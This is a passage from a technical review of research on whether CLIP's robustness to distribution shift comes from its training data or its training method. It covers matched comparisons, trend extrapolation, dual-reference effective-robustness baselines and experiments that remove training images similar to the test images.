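Matched comparisons can mislead in two ways. They rely on the assumption that two models trained on the same images differ only in the factor under study, and most of them score the models by their distance from a trend fitted to ImageNet classifiers.

### The same images, with different training

Fang and colleagues trained their caption model and their label model on the same pictures, but the label model made more passes over them in smaller batches. The label model therefore received about 163,000 weight updates and the caption model about 14,500. It is unclear how much this affects robustness. When Miller and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks after every pass, longer training moved them along the trend line, but those networks had all learned from labels.

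Using the same batch size for both methods would give both models the same number of updates per pass, but it would not solve the problem. The batch size would still affect how difficult the contrastive task is, which it does not do for the labelling task.

Image alterations can change effective robustness by as much as the factors under study. With stronger cropping and mirror-image flips, Fang and colleagues' label model gained 5.6 points on ImageNet, but its average on four shifted sets rose only from about 22 to 23.8 per cent. Extending the trend of their other label models gives about 26 per cent at the new ImageNet accuracy. The change therefore lowered effective robustness by about two points, roughly the size of the difference between captions and labels on ObjectNet.

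Captions and labels also carry different information about the same picture. A caption may mention five objects or none, and a label derived from it may be wrong. In the LAION part of their 100-class collection, Feuer and colleagues found that labels from caption matching agreed with those from a large CLIP model on only 60 per cent of the pictures. If a model trained on captions beats one trained on such labels, the captions may have contained more information, or the contrastive loss may have been less affected by errors.

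A fair comparison would meet the following conditions:

- Both models train on the same pictures. If caption matching discards some of them, the researchers also report what happens when the caption model can use the discarded ones.
- A test of the loss gives both models the same class information, for instance by putting class names into a template. A test of the text keeps the loss fixed.
- The image encoder, its starting weights and the image alterations are the same.
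- The researchers tune the optimiser, batch size and training length equally carefully for each method, and repeat the training to see how much the results vary.
- Both encoders get the same kind of classifier, fitted to the same data, and the ranking holds for more than one kind.
- The models have similar reference accuracies, so that nobody has to extrapolate a trend to compare them.
- The test covers several kinds of shift, and nobody chose its pictures by looking at one model's mistakes.

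Repeated training is expensive, but Kempf and colleagues managed three runs for each of their training mixes.

### From weak models to strong ones

Most models in these experiments are weak. Fang and colleagues' two YFCC models scored below 40 per cent on ImageNet, and their models trained on ImageNet-Captions scored at most 59 per cent. OpenAI's best CLIP model reached 76.2 per cent without any labelled examples. Feuer and colleagues warn against extending trends from weak models to strong ones unless the architecture, loss, dataset, labelling method and measure all stay the same.

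They base the warning partly on results from nearly 1,000 models, almost 100 of them trained on images with text. At very high ImageNet accuracy, the ordinary classifiers no longer followed the straight line on the logit scale. Their accuracy on the shifted sets rose faster than the line predicted and approached that of the image-text models. The two groups were nearly equal on ImageNet-A, but the image-text models stayed ahead on ImageNet-R. A gap between two methods at 40 per cent accuracy may therefore be much smaller, or absent, at 85 per cent.

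But this survey mixes models trained on very different data. If the most accurate classifiers also had larger and more varied training sets, the bend may come from their training images rather than their accuracy. The bend would then support the view that training images matter, but it would give little evidence about whether trends hold when the images stay fixed.

The main defence of extrapolation comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models. For 1,060 CIFAR-10 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, a line on the probit scale explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set of the same kind. Changing a model's settings, the length of training or the number of training images only moved the model along the line.

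A simple model suggests why such lines appear. Suppose that there are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and that each picture is a point in $d$ dimensions, normally distributed around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift changes the centre from $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies the standard deviation by $\gamma$. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 has reference accuracy $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its shifted accuracy satisfies

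$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + \frac{\beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}.$$

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given $\theta$, so the last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. Every classifier, weak or strong, then lies close to the same line. The argument fails if the model learns something about $\Delta$ in training. For example, if $\Delta$ is the change from photographs to sketches, a web collection containing sketches can make $\theta\cdot\Delta$ positive and lift the model off the line.

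Accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data do not follow a line for every shift. On tumour images, models with 95 per cent accuracy on the hospitals in their training data scored between 50 and 95 per cent on a new hospital. On photographs from wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues' results therefore support extrapolation when the shift is known and the training data are fixed, but they don't guarantee that two methods that perform similarly at low accuracy will also do so at high accuracy.

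Even if the lines do continue, a gap in percentage points changes along them. The CLIP model trained on YFCC-15M scored 19.9 per cent on the shifted sets, 4.5 points above the 15.4 predicted by the label models' trend. If that distance stayed fixed on the logit scale, the model would score 7.7 points above the trend where the trend predicts 50 per cent, and 4.5 points above it where it predicts 80. Small differences between weak models could therefore grow before they shrink again as accuracy rises.

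### Measuring against more than one training distribution

Researchers usually measure effective robustness with ImageNet as the reference, even for models that never trained on it. In one case, Miller and colleagues found that a similar mismatch made ordinary classifiers look robust. They tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and its newer version without training them on CIFAR-10, restricting the answers to the relevant classes. These classifiers lay above the CIFAR-10 trend, and further above it than two CLIP models did. The ImageNet classifiers were trained without captions or a contrastive loss, so training on different data was enough to make them look robust.

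Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, argue that the same mismatch inflates CLIP's robustness. A model trained on other data tends to do relatively badly on ImageNet, so the trend predicts a low accuracy on the shifted set, which the model easily exceeds. To test this, they compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models mostly did when the reference was held-out YFCC pictures.

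Their solution is to use both references at once. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on the first reference set and $y$ its accuracy on the second, the predicted shifted accuracy $\beta(x,y)$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b,$$

and effective robustness becomes

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f), \mathrm{acc}_2(f)\big).$$

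The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. Shi and colleagues estimated $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ from more than 100 models in each comparison, trained on ImageNet, a web source or mixtures of the two. They labelled the web reference sets using captions, kept pictures that matched exactly one class, and held out 50 pictures for each class with at least 100 matches. This gave 22,550 YFCC pictures in 451 classes and 20,400 LAION pictures in 408.

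The table shows effective robustness in points, averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The baselines were fitted without the models in the last three rows.

| Models | Reference: ImageNet only | References: ImageNet and the web source |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet models, in the YFCC comparison | −1.6 | 0.1 |
| CLIP trained on YFCC-15M | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet models, in the LAION comparison | −5.1 | 0.0 |
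| CLIP trained on 15 million LAION pairs | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-400M | 22.6 | 1.3 |
| Mu and colleagues' CLIP, trained on YFCC-15M | 5.4 | −1.3 |
| Mu and colleagues' SLIP, trained on YFCC-15M | 10.6 | 3.2 |

The ImageNet models fall below zero in the middle column because Shi and colleagues fitted the single-reference trend to all the models in a comparison, whereas Taori and colleagues had fitted theirs only to standard ImageNet models. Adding the second reference removed most of the differences and greatly improved the predictions. In the LAION comparison, the share of variation in ImageNet-R accuracy that the baseline explained rose from 22 to 98 per cent. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models with text classifiers are not more robust than standard classifiers once the measure accounts for accuracy on both training sources.

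This conclusion depends on what the second accuracy measures. LAION contains many drawings and paintings, so the LAION reference set probably does too. If so, a model that has learned to recognise drawings scores well on that set, and the plane predicts that it will also score well on sketches. The model is still more accurate on sketches than an ImageNet classifier, but the new measure counts that advantage as ordinary accuracy on familiar kinds of picture rather than as robustness.

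The second accuracy can also act as a marker of where a model's training data came from. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be the logits of a model's accuracy on ImageNet, on the web reference and on the shifted set, and let $g$ be 0 for ImageNet models and 1 for web models. Suppose that web training adds $\delta$ to the shifted logit, so that $Z = aX + \delta g$, and adds $\kappa$ to the web logit, so that $Y = X + \kappa g$. Substituting for $g$ gives

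$$Z = \left(a - \frac{\delta}{\kappa}\right)X + \frac{\delta}{\kappa}\,Y.$$

A plane fits these models perfectly and gives them all an effective robustness of zero, however large $\delta$ is. Values near zero therefore show only that the two reference accuracies are enough to predict shifted accuracy, and web training may still help under shift. Testing models left out of the fit does not solve this problem, because those models were trained on the same sources.

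The choice of references changes the meaning of "more robust". With ImageNet as the only reference, a more robust model does better on the shifted set than an ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. With two references, it must do better than its accuracy on both sources would predict. The first measure is more useful for choosing a model to recognise sketches, and the second for judging whether a training method works beyond the kinds of picture in the training data. Fang and colleagues' explanation, that CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models comes from its training data, holds under either measure. Shi and colleagues dispute only whether that advantage should count as robustness.

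Shi and colleagues designed the measure for models with different training data and do not intend it to replace the old one where the data are the same. Even so, their results for Mu and colleagues' models bear on the training method. CLIP and SLIP were trained on the same YFCC pictures, but SLIP, which adds SimCLR's loss to CLIP's, scored 4.5 points higher with two references. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because SimCLR trains on altered copies of the pictures, which may change the training distribution. The measure also requires a sample of each model's training data, so it can't be used on OpenAI's CLIP, whose dataset is private.

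### Training pictures that resemble the test pictures

The claim that training data determine robustness would be less interesting if it meant only that web collections contain the test pictures or very similar ones. Of the 50,889 pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, 1,553 have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with only 18 in ImageNet's training set. CLIP is also more accurate on test pictures when its training data include similar pictures. It recognised up to 69 per cent of the sketches with duplicates in LAION, but only 35 per cent of those whose closest matches there were least similar.

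In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and three colleagues retrained CLIP after removing the training images most similar to the test images. They started with about 200 million deduplicated LAION images and added ImageNet's training images with template captions. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between image embeddings from an existing CLIP model. For each test image, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet's training set. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained ViT-B/32 models in per cent.

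| Pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 45.1 |
| Closest to ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 43.7 |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

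A model trained on ImageNet that scores 68.3 per cent there would score about 14 per cent on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP still scored 44.8 per cent after the closely similar pictures were removed from its training data, so those pictures accounted for only about 15 per cent of its original lead. The researchers concluded that close similarity could not explain most of CLIP's performance, and that other properties of the data must matter more.

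The experiment matched LAION to ImageNet on how similar the closest training picture was, but not on how many pictures were nearly as close. After the removal, the LAION set used to retrain CLIP still had 8.9 million pictures whose similarity to some test sketch came within a tenth of the cut-off, about 68 times as many as ImageNet's 131,000. The team acknowledged that removing dog sketches similar to a test picture left sketches of other animals and objects in place.

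In later work, the group addressed this by sorting images by style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues hand-labelled 19,000 LAION images as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the other images. They trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million LAION images and tested it on five sets of photographs and seven of renditions. Accuracies are in per cent.

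| Training images | Photographic test sets | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6 | 40.7 |

Removing the renditions from the training set nearly halved accuracy on renditions and hardly affected accuracy on photographs. The photographs-only set also excluded ambiguous pictures, such as collages, but adding clear renditions was enough to restore the lost accuracy (second row). Training on more photographs did not close the gap. On test sets cleaned of misplaced pictures, the model trained on photographs was only about 0.4 times as accurate as one trained on a random sample of the same size for most kinds of rendition, whether the training set had 4 million images or 57 million.

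Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that this directly challenges the group's earlier conclusion, and for renditions the challenge succeeds.

Renditions in the training data do not explain CLIP's robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Averaged over these three sets, CLIP trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on LAION's full mix. In the earlier experiment, few LAION pictures were closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet's own pictures were, and removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. Some other property of web photographs must therefore account for the gain on unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, unless part of that gain comes from using ImageNet as the only reference. That remains possible, because Shi and colleagues found that the LAION-400M model's effective robustness on ObjectNet fell from 6.9 points with one reference to −1.4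 with two.

Accuracy on sketches also depends on which sketches the training set contains. The earlier paper had left open whether CLIP could learn from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs to recognise sketches of dogs. Kempf and colleagues tested this by adding sketches of some classes to the training set and measuring accuracy on sketches of others.

| Sketches in the training set | Other images mostly photographs | Other images in several styles |
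|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Other classes that were possible answers in the test | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Classes that were not possible answers | 27.1 | 36.9 |

Training on sketches helped only when the sketched classes were not among the possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a model trained on sketches of some classes learns to treat any sketch as a sign of one of those classes, and so mislabels test sketches of the remaining classes. Adding pictures in the right style can therefore leave a model no more robust, or slightly less, if they cover only part of the class list.
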